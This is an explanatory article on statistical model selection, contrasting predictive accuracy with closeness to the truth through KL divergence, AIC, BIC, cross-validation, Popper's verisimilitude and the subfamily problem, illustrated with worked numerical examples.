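# Predictive accuracy and closeness to the truth in scientific model selection

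## What do predictive accuracy and closeness to the truth mean?

Model selection is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing between rival mathematical descriptions of the same data. An ecologist may have several equations for population growth, or a psychologist several for how quickly people forget a list of words, and the data rarely rule out all but one. Researchers commonly ask how well each equation, once fitted to the existing data, predicts data not yet collected. They also ask how close it is to the truth about whatever produced the data. Scientists often take predictive success as a sign of closeness to the truth, and often with good reason, but the two properties are defined differently, and a model can have much of one and little of the other.

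### A line and a parabola

Suppose two quantities are related by the rule y = 2x + 1, and each measurement of y includes a random error from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The rule and the error together make up the *true distribution*, the probability distribution that generates the data. A researcher who knows the variance of the errors but not the rule measures y once at each of five values of x.

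| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| measured y | −2.2 | −1.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 6.2 |

The researcher considers a straight line, y = ax + b, and a parabola, y = cx² + ax + b. Each is a *model*, a family of curves that share a form but differ in the values of their adjustable parameters. Fixing every parameter picks out one member of the family, called a *hypothesis*, such as y = 2x + 1 with its normal error. The *true model* is the smallest candidate that contains the true distribution, so here it is the line. The parabola also contains the true distribution, at c = 0, but it is a larger family.

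The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability, or probability density, that it gives to the observed data. Statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm, because the log-likelihoods of independent measurements add up. The *maximum-likelihood fit* of a model is the member of the family with the highest likelihood. When the errors are normal with a fixed variance, this is the curve with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. For these five points, the best line is y = 2.1x + 1.1, with a sum of squares of 2.94, and the best parabola is y = 0.4x² + 2.1x + 0.3, with a sum of squares of 0.70.

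The parabola had to fit at least as well as the line, since every line is a parabola with c = 0. Its bend of 0.4 comes entirely from the errors in these five measurements. If the researcher repeats the experiment at the same values of x, the errors will be different and the bend will make the parabola's predictions worse.

| Hypothesis | Log-likelihood of the five points | Average log-likelihood of five new points | KL divergence from the true distribution |
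|---|---|---|---|
| Best parabola | −4.94 | −8.29 | 1.195 |
| Best line | −6.06 | −7.17 | 0.075 |
| True rule, y = 2x + 1 | −6.14 | −7.09 | 0 |

The parabola fits the old data best, followed by the line and then the truth. On new data the order is reversed. This is *overfitting*, which means adjusting a model to random noise and thereby worsening its predictions. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, define overfitting by comparing two nested models, where the larger contains the smaller as the parabola contains the line. The larger model overfits relative to the smaller if it does at least as well on the data used for fitting but worse on new data.

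Experiments by Riha and colleagues also show that overfitting depends on how a model is fitted as well as on how many parameters it has. They fitted large models by Bayesian methods, which average over parameter values instead of picking the best ones, and chose the starting probabilities so that the range of plausible predictions stayed stable as the models grew. These large models typically predicted at least as well as the smaller ones that a selection procedure picked. So the parabola overfits here because it was fitted by maximum likelihood to five points.

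### KL divergence and predictive accuracy

The last column of the table gives the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average loss in log-likelihood from using one distribution when the data come from another. For a true distribution f and a hypothesis g,

D(f‖g) = E[log f(x) − log g(x)],

where E stands for the average over data x drawn from f. Take a fair coin and a hypothesis that puts the chance of heads at 0.6. When heads comes up, the hypothesis gains 0.182 in log-likelihood over the truth; when tails comes up, it loses 0.223. The two happen equally often, so the average loss is about 0.020 per toss. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. For two normal distributions with variance 1, it is half the squared difference between their means, and adding this up over the five values of x gives the 0.075 and 1.195 in the table.

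These figures describe two particular hypotheses, fitted to one particular data set. To judge a *model*, one has to average over the data sets that the researcher might have drawn. Fatollahi (2023), in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism*, sets out the definition. Draw a data set y from the true distribution and find the model's maximum-likelihood fit, θ̂(y). Then draw a fresh data set x from the same distribution and record the log-likelihood that the fitted hypothesis gives to it. The average of this score over both y and x is the model's *predictive accuracy*, a name that the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave it:

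A(F) = E[log g(x | θ̂(y))].

The KL divergence of a model is likewise the average divergence of its fitted hypothesis, and the definitions then give

A(F) = E[log f(x)] − D(F).

The term E[log f(x)] involves the true distribution alone, so it is the same for every candidate. Whichever model has the higher predictive accuracy therefore has the lower KL divergence, and by the same margin. In the example the constant is −7.09. Each parameter estimated from the noisy points costs half a unit on average, so the line, with two, has a divergence of 1.0 and a predictive accuracy of −8.09, while the parabola, with three, has 1.5 and −8.59. (The researcher's actual line was a lucky one, much nearer to the truth than lines fitted to five such points usually are.)

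Ranking models by accuracy is therefore ranking them by closeness to the truth, if closeness means KL divergence. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) point out in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* that the average negative log-likelihood of a hypothesis equals its KL divergence plus a constant, the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the data are in themselves. That entropy is unknown and can be very hard to estimate, so a researcher can learn that the line is half a unit closer than the parabola without learning whether either is close. Choi and colleagues make the same complaint about Bayesian posterior probabilities, the probabilities of models given the data, since a model may score highly only because its rivals are worse.

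Both averages also assume that the new data come from the same source as the old, so they don't measure how well a model predicts the results of new kinds of experiments, which scientists frequently want to know. Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, gives the example of the Rescorla-Wagner model, a 1972 theory of how animals learn to associate events. The model accounted well for a range of known effects, but in her view its most impressive achievement was predicting new phenomena in kinds of experiments that nobody had yet run.

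### What "finding the truth" can mean

A statistician who asks whether a selection method finds the truth may have quite different achievements in mind.

One goal is to *approach the true distribution*, so that the KL divergence of the chosen hypothesis shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. This requires only that the probabilities come out nearly right. A weaker form of this goal makes sense even when the set of candidate models is *misspecified*, meaning that none of them contains the true distribution. Each model still has a member closest to the truth, and a method can approach that member.

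Another is to *name the true model*, here the line. The hypothesis y = 0.01x² + 2x + 1 has a divergence from the true distribution of 0.0017 for a set of five measurements, so the researcher would have to repeat the experiment almost 1,200 times before the expected loss added up to 2 units of log-likelihood. The difference hardly matters for prediction. But the hypothesis has a bend, so it lies outside the true model, and a method that selected it would have named the wrong family. As Fatollahi notes, the bend can be arbitrarily small, so no standard of predictive success, however strict, guarantees the right family. If all the candidates are misspecified, none of them is the true model.

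Closeness to the truth can also mean getting the quantities, the form and the causes right, which is what most scientists outside statistics would mean by it. KL divergence doesn't measure this. The curves y = x and y = sin(x) nearly coincide around zero, differing by less than 0.0002 at x = 0.1, but at x = 3 their values are 3 and 0.14. A researcher with data only from near zero could choose the wrong function and still make excellent predictions in that range. Fatollahi sees Newtonian mechanics similarly, as close to the truth in the nineteenth century over the sizes and speeds that physicists had then observed.

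A small error in a law's mathematical form can seriously mislead us about causes. Newton rejected the theory that whirlpools of fine matter drive the planets in part because he believed that a vortex acts only on a planet's surface, whereas gravity grows with volume, as the cube of the radius R. He sometimes favoured an all-pervading ether that acts on the whole body of the planet. Fatollahi asks what would follow if the best-fitting law had gravity growing as R to the power 3 + δ, for some tiny δ. Its predictions could match those of R³ to any chosen precision, but the ether explanation would lose its support. Fatollahi also considers a true curve that is the sum of two waves, each produced by a separate partial cause. A polynomial can approximate the sum as closely as we like, but nobody would guess from the polynomial that there were two causes.

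KL divergence can also be enormous when a scientist would consider a model nearly perfect. Navarro compares a law by which every trial succeeds with a rival that treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. If one of 100 trials fails, the law gives the results a probability of zero and the rival gives them 1 in 10,100. The rival therefore predicts the results better, although the law is nearly right in any practical sense. Navarro calls the example silly, since a law that allowed for measurement error would not be ruled out by one failure. Still, it shows that KL divergence is one way of making "close to the truth" precise, and that a scientist may reasonably mean something else by the phrase.

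### Popper's problem

Philosophers have tried to define *truthlikeness*, or verisimilitude, which is how close a theory, possibly a false one, is to the whole truth about its subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses the example of the number of planets in the solar system, which is 8. "There are 9 planets" and "there are 9 billion planets" are both false, but the first is far closer to the truth. Among true statements, "there are between 7 and 9 planets" is closer to the whole truth than "there are 0 or more planets", which rules out no number.

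Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that theories can be refuted but never proved, needed a notion of closeness to the truth. He thought that science aims at the truth, that nearly all its past theories are false, and that it nevertheless makes progress. These beliefs are consistent only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Popper saw that high probability cannot be the measure of closeness, because the less a theory rules out, the more probable it is. For example, "Either it will rain or it will not" is certain to be true but gives no information about the weather.

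In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper proposed a definition of closeness to the truth. The true statements that follow logically from a theory make up its truth content, and the false ones make up its falsity content. A theory A is closer to the truth than a theory B if A has more truth content without more falsity content, or less falsity content without less truth content. "More" means that A has all of B's consequences of that kind and some others.

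In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the proof in two steps, which are easy to follow with the planets as an example.

A false theory's truth content cannot grow without its falsity content growing too. For example, adding the truth "the Earth goes round the Sun" to the false theory "there are 9 planets" should improve it, but the enlarged theory also entails the false conjunction "there are 9 planets and the Earth goes round the Sun", which the original did not entail. The same happens whenever one false theory has a true consequence that another lacks, because joining that consequence to a falsehood the first theory entails gives a false conjunction that the second does not entail.

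Suppose we now try to improve a theory by cutting out an error. We start with "there are 9 planets and the Sun goes round the Earth" and drop the second half. The original theory entails the conditional "if there are 9 planets, the Sun goes round the Earth". This is part of its truth content, because in standard logic a conditional with a false antecedent is true. The shorter theory does not entail the conditional; if it did, it would also entail that the Sun goes round the Earth. Falsity content therefore never shrinks without truth content shrinking as well, so a false theory cannot be improved in either of the two ways Popper's definition allows.

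Popper accepted the result. Comparing only the true consequences of theories does not repair his definition, because among false theories it favours whichever is logically stronger. It would rank "there are 9 planets, all made of green cheese" above "there are 9 planets". Later definitions count only some of a theory's consequences, or measure how closely the situations it allows resemble the actual one.

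The failure concerned what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the *logical problem*, which is how to define closeness to the truth. The *epistemological problem* is how anyone could tell, from evidence, which of two theories is closer. Popper kept the two problems apart, and took a theory's survival of tests that its rival had failed as a fallible indication that it was closer. Both problems have workable answers for KL divergence. The formula defines the distance from the truth, and Akaike's criterion (AIC), which corrects a model's maximum likelihood for its number of parameters, estimates from data how much models differ in that distance. Fatollahi therefore proposes that philosophers adopt the statistical notion, so that calling a successful theory "approximately true" means that its predictions are close to the truth in KL divergence. He acknowledges that a theory can meet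 this standard while its form, its basic ideas and the things it posits bear no resemblance to the truth.

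## How can a false model predict better than a true one?

A true model is a set of distributions that includes the true one. To pick out that distribution, researchers have to estimate the model's parameters from noisy data, and the estimates are never exactly right. A false model with fewer parameters has less estimation error, so it can predict better if it is only slightly false.

### A wrong mean and an estimated one

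Suppose that measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and a known standard deviation of 1. One researcher uses a model that fixes the mean at 0. This zero-mean model has no adjustable parameters and is false. Another researcher lets the mean take any value and estimates it by the average of n measurements. This free-mean model is true because it allows a mean of 0.1.

We can compare the two models by the squared distance between the mean each researcher uses and the true mean. The zero-mean model is always off by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01. The average of n measurements varies around 0.1 with variance 1/n, so the free-mean model's expected squared error is 1/n.

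| Number of measurements | Squared error, zero-mean model | Expected squared error, free-mean model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The false model predicts better until n reaches 100, and at n = 25 its squared error is a quarter of the true model's. KL divergence is half the squared error here, so it ranks the two models the same way. With 25 measurements, the false model also predicts better in about 62% of individual samples, because in those the sample average is further from 0.1 than 0 is.

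The gain is small if the aim is to predict single measurements. Each new measurement has its own variance of 1, so the total expected squared error at n = 25 is 1.01 for the false model and 1.04 for the true one. The difference matters more for estimating the average of a large population.

Sober (2002) points out in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* that the true member of a true model is always the best predictor, but a true model is not always the best predictor among models. The free-mean model is only the claim that the mean is some number or other, which is true but useless for prediction. To make a prediction, the researcher has to use a specific claim, such as "the mean is 0.34", which is almost certainly false. The comparison is therefore between two false hypotheses, and the one from the false model is often nearer to the truth.

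### Squared bias plus variance

The example is a case of a general rule. Let m̂ be an estimate of some quantity μ, and let E stand for the average over the data sets that the researcher might have drawn. Then

E(m̂ − μ)² = (E m̂ − μ)² + E(m̂ − E m̂)².

The first term on the right is the square of the *bias*, which is how far the estimate is off on average. The second is the *variance*, which is how much the estimate changes from one data set to the next. The formula comes from writing m̂ − μ as (m̂ − E m̂) + (E m̂ − μ), squaring it and taking the average, which makes the cross term zero. The zero-mean model has a bias of −0.1 and no variance, and the free-mean model has no bias and a variance of 1/n.

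Researchers can also choose a compromise between bias and variance. At n = 25, multiplying the sample average by 0.2 gives a bias of −0.08 and a variance of 0.0016, for an expected squared error of 0.008. This is lower than either model's error, but researchers would need to know the true mean to work out the best multiplier.

The statistician Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses the same decomposition to explain why scientists who want to explain and scientists who want to predict should build different models. For a new observation Y with known inputs x, and a fitted function f̂, the expected prediction error is

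Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂(x)).

No model can reduce Var(Y), the noise in the observation. In Shmueli's account, a researcher who wants to explain concentrates on reducing bias, to represent the underlying theory as accurately as possible, while one who wants to predict minimises the sum of squared bias and estimation variance, sometimes giving up theoretical accuracy to do so.

Shmueli then asks when a regression that leaves out relevant variables predicts better than the correct one. Citing a general result by Wu, Harris and McAuley, she reports that leaving out q variables lowers the expected prediction error when

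qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂.

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, X₂ holds the values of the omitted variables, and β₂ holds their true coefficients. The matrix I − H₁ removes whatever the remaining variables can reproduce. The right-hand side is therefore the part of the omitted variables' effect that the smaller model loses, and the left-hand side is the noise it avoids by estimating q fewer coefficients.

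Suppose the truth is now a parabola, y = cx² + 2x + 1, with the same five values of x from −2 to 2 and the same error variance of 1. The line is now the false model. It can match the average of x² over the five points, which is 2, but not the bend. This leaves remainders of 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, whose squares add up to 14. The line predicts better when 14c² < 1, which means c is between about −0.267 and 0.267. At c = 0.2, the line predicts better with one measurement at each x. With two measurements at each x, the 14 becomes 28, and the parabola predicts better.

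Shmueli lists the conditions that favour the incomplete model, and the inequality accounts for all of them. σ² is large when the data are very noisy. The right-hand side is small when the omitted variables have small true coefficients or a narrow range, or when there are few data. If the predictors are highly correlated, the remaining variables can stand in for the missing ones. These conditions are common in the social sciences and biology. Shmueli endorses Hagerty and Srinivasan's 1991 warning that applied researchers have no right to infer that a model is "truer" because it predicts better.

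### Where Akaike's penalty comes from

The researcher in the example does not know that the mean is 0.1, so they cannot calculate which model predicts better at a given n. Akaike's criterion estimates this from the data. Forster and Sober, whose 1994 paper introduced Akaike's work to philosophers, prove the result for a simple special case in an appendix. For a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a variance of 1, the proof needs only a little algebra.

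The log-likelihood of a hypothesis with mean m is a constant minus half the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and m. Writing x̄ for the sample average, we can split that sum in two:

Σ(xᵢ − m)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − m)².

*In-sample fit overstates a model's predictive accuracy.* The sum is smallest at m = x̄, so this is the maximum-likelihood fit. Its log-likelihood exceeds that of the true hypothesis, m = μ, by n(x̄ − μ)²/2. Since (x̄ − μ)² averages 1/n, the fitted hypothesis scores on average half a unit higher than the true one on the old data, entirely because it fits noise.

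*Fitting lowers predictive accuracy.* Suppose the researcher now draws n new measurements. Each has an expected squared distance of 1 from μ and 1 + (x̄ − μ)² from x̄. The expected log-likelihood of the fitted hypothesis is therefore lower than that of the true one by n(x̄ − μ)²/2, which again averages half a unit. This loss equals what the fitted hypothesis gained on the old data by following the noise.

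*The corrections add up.* The true hypothesis has the same expected log-likelihood on old and new data, because nobody used the data to choose it. On average, then, the fitted hypothesis scores half a unit above this level on the old data and half a unit below it on the new. Subtracting 1 from the maximum log-likelihood gives an estimate of predictive accuracy that is right on average. With k parameters the same argument gives a correction of k. Akaike multiplied the result by −2, which yields

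AIC = −2 log(maximum likelihood) + 2k.

The zero-mean model needs no correction because it has no parameters to fit. Its AIC minus that of the free-mean model is nx̄² − 2, so the researcher should estimate the mean only if the sample average is more than √2 (about 1.41) standard errors from zero. With 25 measurements, that means an average beyond ±0.283. When the true mean is 0.1, this happens in about 21% of samples, and the researcher keeps the false model in the rest. Choosing between the models this way gives an expected squared error of about 0.031. That is better than always estimating the mean (0.04) but much worse than always using zero (0.01), because the samples in which AIC selects the free-mean model are mostly those whose average is far too high or too low.

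For the five points of the previous section, the line has an AIC score of 16.1 and the parabola 15.9, so a researcher who chose the model with the lowest score would pick the parabola, which predicts worse. AIC's estimates are right on average, but each one varies with the sample. Statisticians who use AIC usually treat models within 2 units of the best as well supported, and by that standard the line is still a serious candidate.

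Sober names three assumptions in Akaike's derivation. Akaike measures distance from the truth by KL divergence. He assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, with the same function connecting the variables and the same distribution of inputs. He also assumes that, over repeated samples, the estimates of each parameter follow a normal distribution. The calculation above also used the correct variance. If the real variance were 4 and the researcher assumed 1, each half-unit would become 2, and the right correction for a single parameter would be 4.

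Sample size matters too. Larski (2012), in *The problem of model selection and scientific realism*, argues that AIC remains a viable method despite philosophical criticism, though one among several. His example uses 13 samples of Portland cement and four ingredients that might predict the heat given off as the cement hardens. AIC ranks a three-ingredient model best of the 15 possible models, ahead of a two-ingredient model by only 0.45. But when researchers must also estimate the error variance, as they must here, the penalty of 2k is too lenient for small samples. The usual correction is to add 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), which puts the two-ingredient model ahead by 3.1.

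### The subfamily problem

The penalty depends on the number of adjustable parameters, so a researcher can avoid it by fitting a large model, taking its best-fitting member, and declaring a new family that contains only that hypothesis. The new family has no adjustable parameters and so receives no penalty, yet it fits the data as well as the large model did. It therefore has a better AIC score than every other family whose members all belong to the large model. Forster and Sober described this themselves and called it the *subfamily problem*.

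The best parabola for the five points is y = 0.4x² + 2.1x + 0.3. Treated as a family of one, with no adjustable parameters, it has an AIC of 9.9, more than 6 units better than the line's. But its average log-likelihood on new data was −8.29, or 16.6 on the AIC scale, so its AIC was 6.7 units too low. On average the gap would be 6, which is exactly the penalty AIC adds for three adjustable parameters.

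This seems to contradict Akaike's theorem, under which the estimate is unbiased for any family, including a family with only one member. Forster and Sober answered by distinguishing two kinds of bias. Suppose someone weighs an object on a kitchen scale, tosses a fair coin, and adds 10 kg to the reading for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. The method is unbiased because the additions and subtractions cancel over many tosses. But anyone who sees the coin land heads knows that this figure is too high. Forster and Sober call such a figure *epistemically biased* and argue that the AIC of a family built from the data is biased in this way.

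Their argument can be followed in the one-parameter case. If a family fixes the mean at m, the estimate of its accuracy contains an error that is the same for every family, plus a further error of

n(m − μ)(x̄ − μ).

They call this further part the *subfamily error*. For an m chosen in advance it averages zero, because x̄ is as likely to fall above μ as below it. With 25 measurements, a true mean of 0.1 and a sample average of 0.3, the estimate for a family fixed at 0.3 is too high by 1 unit of log-likelihood. If the sample average were −0.1, the estimate would be too low by 1. But if a researcher sets m equal to x̄ after seeing the data, the error becomes n(x̄ − μ)², which is never negative. For models with many parameters, Forster and Sober say in geometrical terms that the error is large and positive when the best member of a small family lies close to the hypothesis that fits the data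 best.

Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, accept most of this reasoning but think it rejects too much. If a theory had specified one particular cubic curve before anyone collected the data, and the best-fitting cubic then turned out to be almost the same curve, the match would be excellent evidence for the theory. But Forster and Sober's reasoning would seem to make the score of the family containing only that curve suspect, because this family also has few parameters and lies close to the data.

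Fatollahi and Alishahi simulated ten million data sets of 100 points each. When they treated the best-fitting cubic in each data set as a family of its own, its estimated accuracy was too high by an average of 4.0 units of log-likelihood, one unit for each of its four parameters. They then chose a fixed cubic close to the truth and looked only at the data sets whose best-fitting cubic was near it. In those data sets, the fixed cubic's estimated accuracy was 3.2 units better than that of the whole cubic family, and only 0.4 units of that difference were due to error.

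They argue that the important question is how the hypothesis got onto the list. If the researcher had drawn different data, the theory's cubic would have stayed the same, but the cubic built from the data would have been a different curve, again made to fit. Akaike's theorem covers a family that stays fixed as the data vary. Fatollahi and Alishahi therefore require that a researcher have a positive reason, independent of the current data, for considering each candidate. Larski makes a similar point, adding that the list of models can come before or after the data, so long as nobody used the data to draw it up.

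The requirement also rules out very long lists. A researcher could enter every possible cubic as a separate family without looking at the data, and the lowest score would still go to the same overfitted curve as before. Even with a reasonable list, the best score overstates predictive accuracy on average, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. The zero-mean model meets the requirement if the researcher had some reason to expect no effect, but a model whose mean was fixed at 0.3 because the sample average was 0.3 does not.

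Schwarz's Bayesian criterion (BIC), which penalizes each parameter by ln(n) instead of 2, is open to the same trick. Fatollahi and Alishahi reply that BIC is meant to compare how probable models are. A single curve out of a continuum has a prior probability of zero unless someone had a reason to single it out, and that probability stays zero however well the curve fits the data.

The philosopher Kieseppä (2001), in *Statistical Model Selection Criteria and the Philosophical Problem of Underdetermination*, argues that a difficulty related to the subfamily problem has analogies in all legitimate applications of the criteria, not just in artificial examples. This is plausible, since even the choice between a fixed and an estimated mean is open to the trick. He finds that only some applications have an analogue of Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things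 examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. All the emeralds examined before that date are then both green and grue, so the evidence fits two incompatible predictions equally well. A researcher can do something similar in curve fitting by defining a new variable that turns a wiggly curve into a straight line with two parameters.

If Kieseppä is right, no formula that counts parameters can also determine which families should be considered. Fatollahi and Alishahi's requirement is consistent with this, since it leaves that choice to the researcher's background knowledge. Leaving it there seems right, but it means that AIC's estimates are only as trustworthy as the reasons for choosing those families.

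### Null hypotheses that nobody believes

Sober uses Akaike's framework to explain why scientists often test hypotheses they already know to be false, and often decline to reject them. His example compares two large populations of corn plants. The null hypothesis is that their mean heights are equal, and the alternative is that they differ. No scientist could believe that two large populations have exactly the same mean height, so scientists know the null is false before they measure any plants.

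Suppose the sample means are 62 and 64 inches. The best-fitting member of the null puts both populations at 63 inches, and the best-fitting member of the alternative puts them at 62 and 64. The alternative fits the samples better, but the null may well give more accurate predictions for new plants. If the true means were 62.8 and 63.4, for instance, the null's estimates would have a total squared error of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the alternative's.

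How likely this is depends on sample size. Suppose heights have a known standard deviation of 5 inches and the researcher measured 20 plants from each population. The 2-inch difference then improves the fit by 1.6 units on the AIC scale, less than the 2-unit penalty for the extra parameter, so the researcher should predict with the null. With 100 plants from each population, the improvement would be 8 units, and the alternative would be the better choice.

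A second example in Sober's paper concerns the *molecular clock*, the hypothesis that two lineages descended from a common ancestor have accumulated DNA changes at the same rate. Biologists compare it with a model that allows the rates to be equal or unequal. That model cannot be false, and the clock almost certainly is, so no data could change anyone's mind about which is true. Yet biologists still test the two models against data and sometimes keep the clock. Sober thinks this makes sense if they want to know which model predicts better, but little sense if they want to know which is true. He uses such cases to develop a wider defence of instrumentalism, the view that theories should be judged as instruments of prediction.

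This account only roughly describes what scientists do. Sober notes that the usual significance test for one extra parameter favours simplicity more strongly than AIC does. At the conventional 5% level, a researcher keeps the null unless the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, while the threshold under AIC is 1.41. With 30 corn plants from each population, a difference of 2 inches is 1.55 standard errors, so the usual test would retain the null although AIC favours the alternative. Sober also mentions a simpler explanation, that scientists keep false nulls because they have accepted the standard statistical methods, and he leaves open whether those methods are sound.

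## Does picking the best predictor lead to the true model as data accumulate?

Always keeping the model with the best estimated predictions, as judged by AIC or the most common forms of cross-validation, does not guarantee that a researcher will end up with the true model as data accumulate. This holds even though more data reduce the estimation error that can make a true model predict worse than a simpler false one.

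Statisticians call a rule *selection consistent* if its probability of choosing the true model tends to 1 as data accumulate. In *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, Arlot and Celisse (2009) call the goal of finding the true model *identification* and the goal of approaching the true distribution *estimation*. They give BIC as an example of a rule built for identification and AIC as one built for estimation.

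### One idle parameter

Suppose again that measurements come from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1, but that the true mean is exactly 0. Both the zero-mean model and the free-mean model now contain the true distribution. The zero-mean model counts as the true model because it is smaller, while the free-mean model has a parameter it doesn't need. Dutta, Bogdan and Ghosh (2015), in *Model Selection and Multiple Testing*, report that this situation has puzzled philosophers of science, who ask how anyone could reject the larger model when it is true whenever the smaller one is. Bayesians answer that parsimony favours the smaller model.

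Estimating the mean still improves the fit by nx̄², where x̄ is the average of the n measurements. A researcher using AIC therefore includes the unnecessary parameter when nx̄² exceeds the penalty of 2, and one using BIC includes it when nx̄² exceeds ln(n).

The average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so √n·x̄ follows the standard normal distribution for every n. Its square, nx̄², follows the *chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom*, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable.

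| Number of measurements | AIC's charge | Probability of adopting the idle parameter | BIC's charge | Probability of adopting the idle parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.157 | 2.30 | 0.129 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.157 | 4.61 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.157 | 6.91 | 0.0086 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.157 | 9.21 | 0.0024 |

More data bring the average closer to 0, but AIC's threshold for adopting the parameter, an average of 1.41/√n, shrinks at the same rate. BIC's threshold shrinks more slowly, so BIC adopts the unnecessary parameter less and less often. Dutta and colleagues point out that AIC used this way is a significance test with an error rate of 0.157 instead of the conventional 0.05.

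The same result holds well beyond this example. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that when the smaller of two nested models is true, the improvement in fit from the larger one follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. With two unnecessary parameters, the improvement exceeds AIC's penalty of 4 with probability e⁻², or about 0.135.

The zero-mean model is the better predictor here at every sample size, so a researcher who knew both models' predictive accuracy would always choose correctly. But researchers have to estimate that accuracy. However large n is, the zero-mean model's true advantage is 1 unit on the AIC scale, and the estimate of that advantage has a standard deviation of 1.41, so AIC keeps picking the free-mean model some of the time. If the true mean were not 0, the free-mean model's advantage would grow in proportion to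 n and the standard deviation of its estimate only in proportion to √n, so AIC would eventually pick the free-mean model almost every time. The AIC errors that persist as n grows therefore all favour models that are true but too large.

### Where BIC's penalty comes from

Gideon Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 from Bayesian model comparison. A Bayesian judges a model by its *marginal likelihood*, the average likelihood of its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is weighted by its prior probability, which is how probable it was before the data came in. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*.

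With 100 measurements, only means within roughly 0.1 of the sample average give the data a likelihood near the maximum, and with 10,000, only means within roughly 0.01 do. The free-mean model's prior covers a much wider range, so the fraction of its probability that falls on well-fitting means shrinks as 1/√n. The model's marginal likelihood is about the maximum likelihood times this fraction. With k parameters the fraction is proportional to n^(−k/2), and multiplying its logarithm by −2 gives BIC's penalty, k ln(n).

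As Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, explain, the choice of prior affects only terms that stay constant as n grows, and BIC leaves these out. The normal example shows how good the approximation is. If the prior for the mean is itself a standard normal distribution, twice the logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of the zero-mean model is

ln(n + 1) − nx̄² · n/(n + 1),

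while the difference in BIC is ln(n) − nx̄².

BIC's larger penalty makes it more likely than AIC to leave out the extra parameter when its true value is not 0. If the true mean is again 0.1, the free-mean model predicts better once there are more than 100 measurements. At n = 400, a researcher using AIC picks that model in 72% of samples, and one using BIC in only 33%. BIC favours it in most samples only above about 650 measurements. BIC is still consistent, because nx̄² grows in proportion to n when the mean is not 0 and eventually exceeds ln(n).

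Consistency is thus a guarantee only about the limit of infinite data, and a finite sample can be far from that limit. Ding and colleagues simulated time series in which each value depended on the previous ten, and fitted models that used between one and fifteen previous values. The true model predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but with 100 or 500 a smaller model did, and the best size was unstable.

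### Black ravens

*Leave-one-out cross-validation* estimates predictive accuracy without counting parameters. The researcher sets aside one observation, fits each model to the rest, records the probability each fitted model assigns to the omitted observation, and repeats this for every observation. In large samples the method ranks models as AIC does, so it is also inconsistent.

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, show what this means for a simple law such as "all ravens are black". The law gives every raven a probability of 1 of being black. The rival model allows any probability from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. Suppose a researcher observes n ravens and all are black.

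The law predicts each raven that the researcher sets aside with probability 1. The rival, having seen n − 1 black ravens, predicts that the next will be black with probability n/(n + 1). Over all n ravens the law scores 1 and the rival scores

(n/(n + 1))ⁿ,

which tends to 1/e, about 0.368. Dividing each score by their sum turns them into weights, so the law's weight tends to 1/(1 + 0.368), or 0.731.

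The Bayes factor, by contrast, keeps growing as more black ravens are observed. Under the rival's uniform prior, the probability that n ravens are all black is the average of θⁿ over θ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). Under the law, that probability is 1, so the Bayes factor in favour of the law is n + 1.

| Black ravens observed | Leave-one-out weight of the law | Bayes factor for the law | Probability of the law, if both began at 0.5 |
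|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 11 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.730 | 101 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.731 | 10,001 | 0.9999 |

The two methods agree after one raven but differ from then on, because they test the rival after it has been fitted to different amounts of data. The Bayes factor's 1/(n + 1) is the product ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × n/(n + 1), where each factor is the probability the rival gave to the next raven's color, based on the ravens already seen. The Bayes factor therefore includes the rival's poor early predictions, while leave-one-out uses only the last and best factor, raised to the power n. Gronau and Wagenmakers describe this as giving both models advance access to all the data but one observation, which helps the complex model more than the simple one.

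Gronau and Wagenmakers also get the limit of 0.731 for a coin that lands heads exactly half the time, and for normal data whose average is exactly 0. AIC gives the same figure in these two cases, because a simple model that fits perfectly leads by 2 units, which gives it a weight of e/(1 + e), or 0.731. In the raven example, the limit depends on the rival's prior. Under a common alternative to the uniform prior, the weight of the law that all ravens are black starts at 0.667 after one raven and falls towards 0.622, so each further black raven slightly weakens the support for the law.

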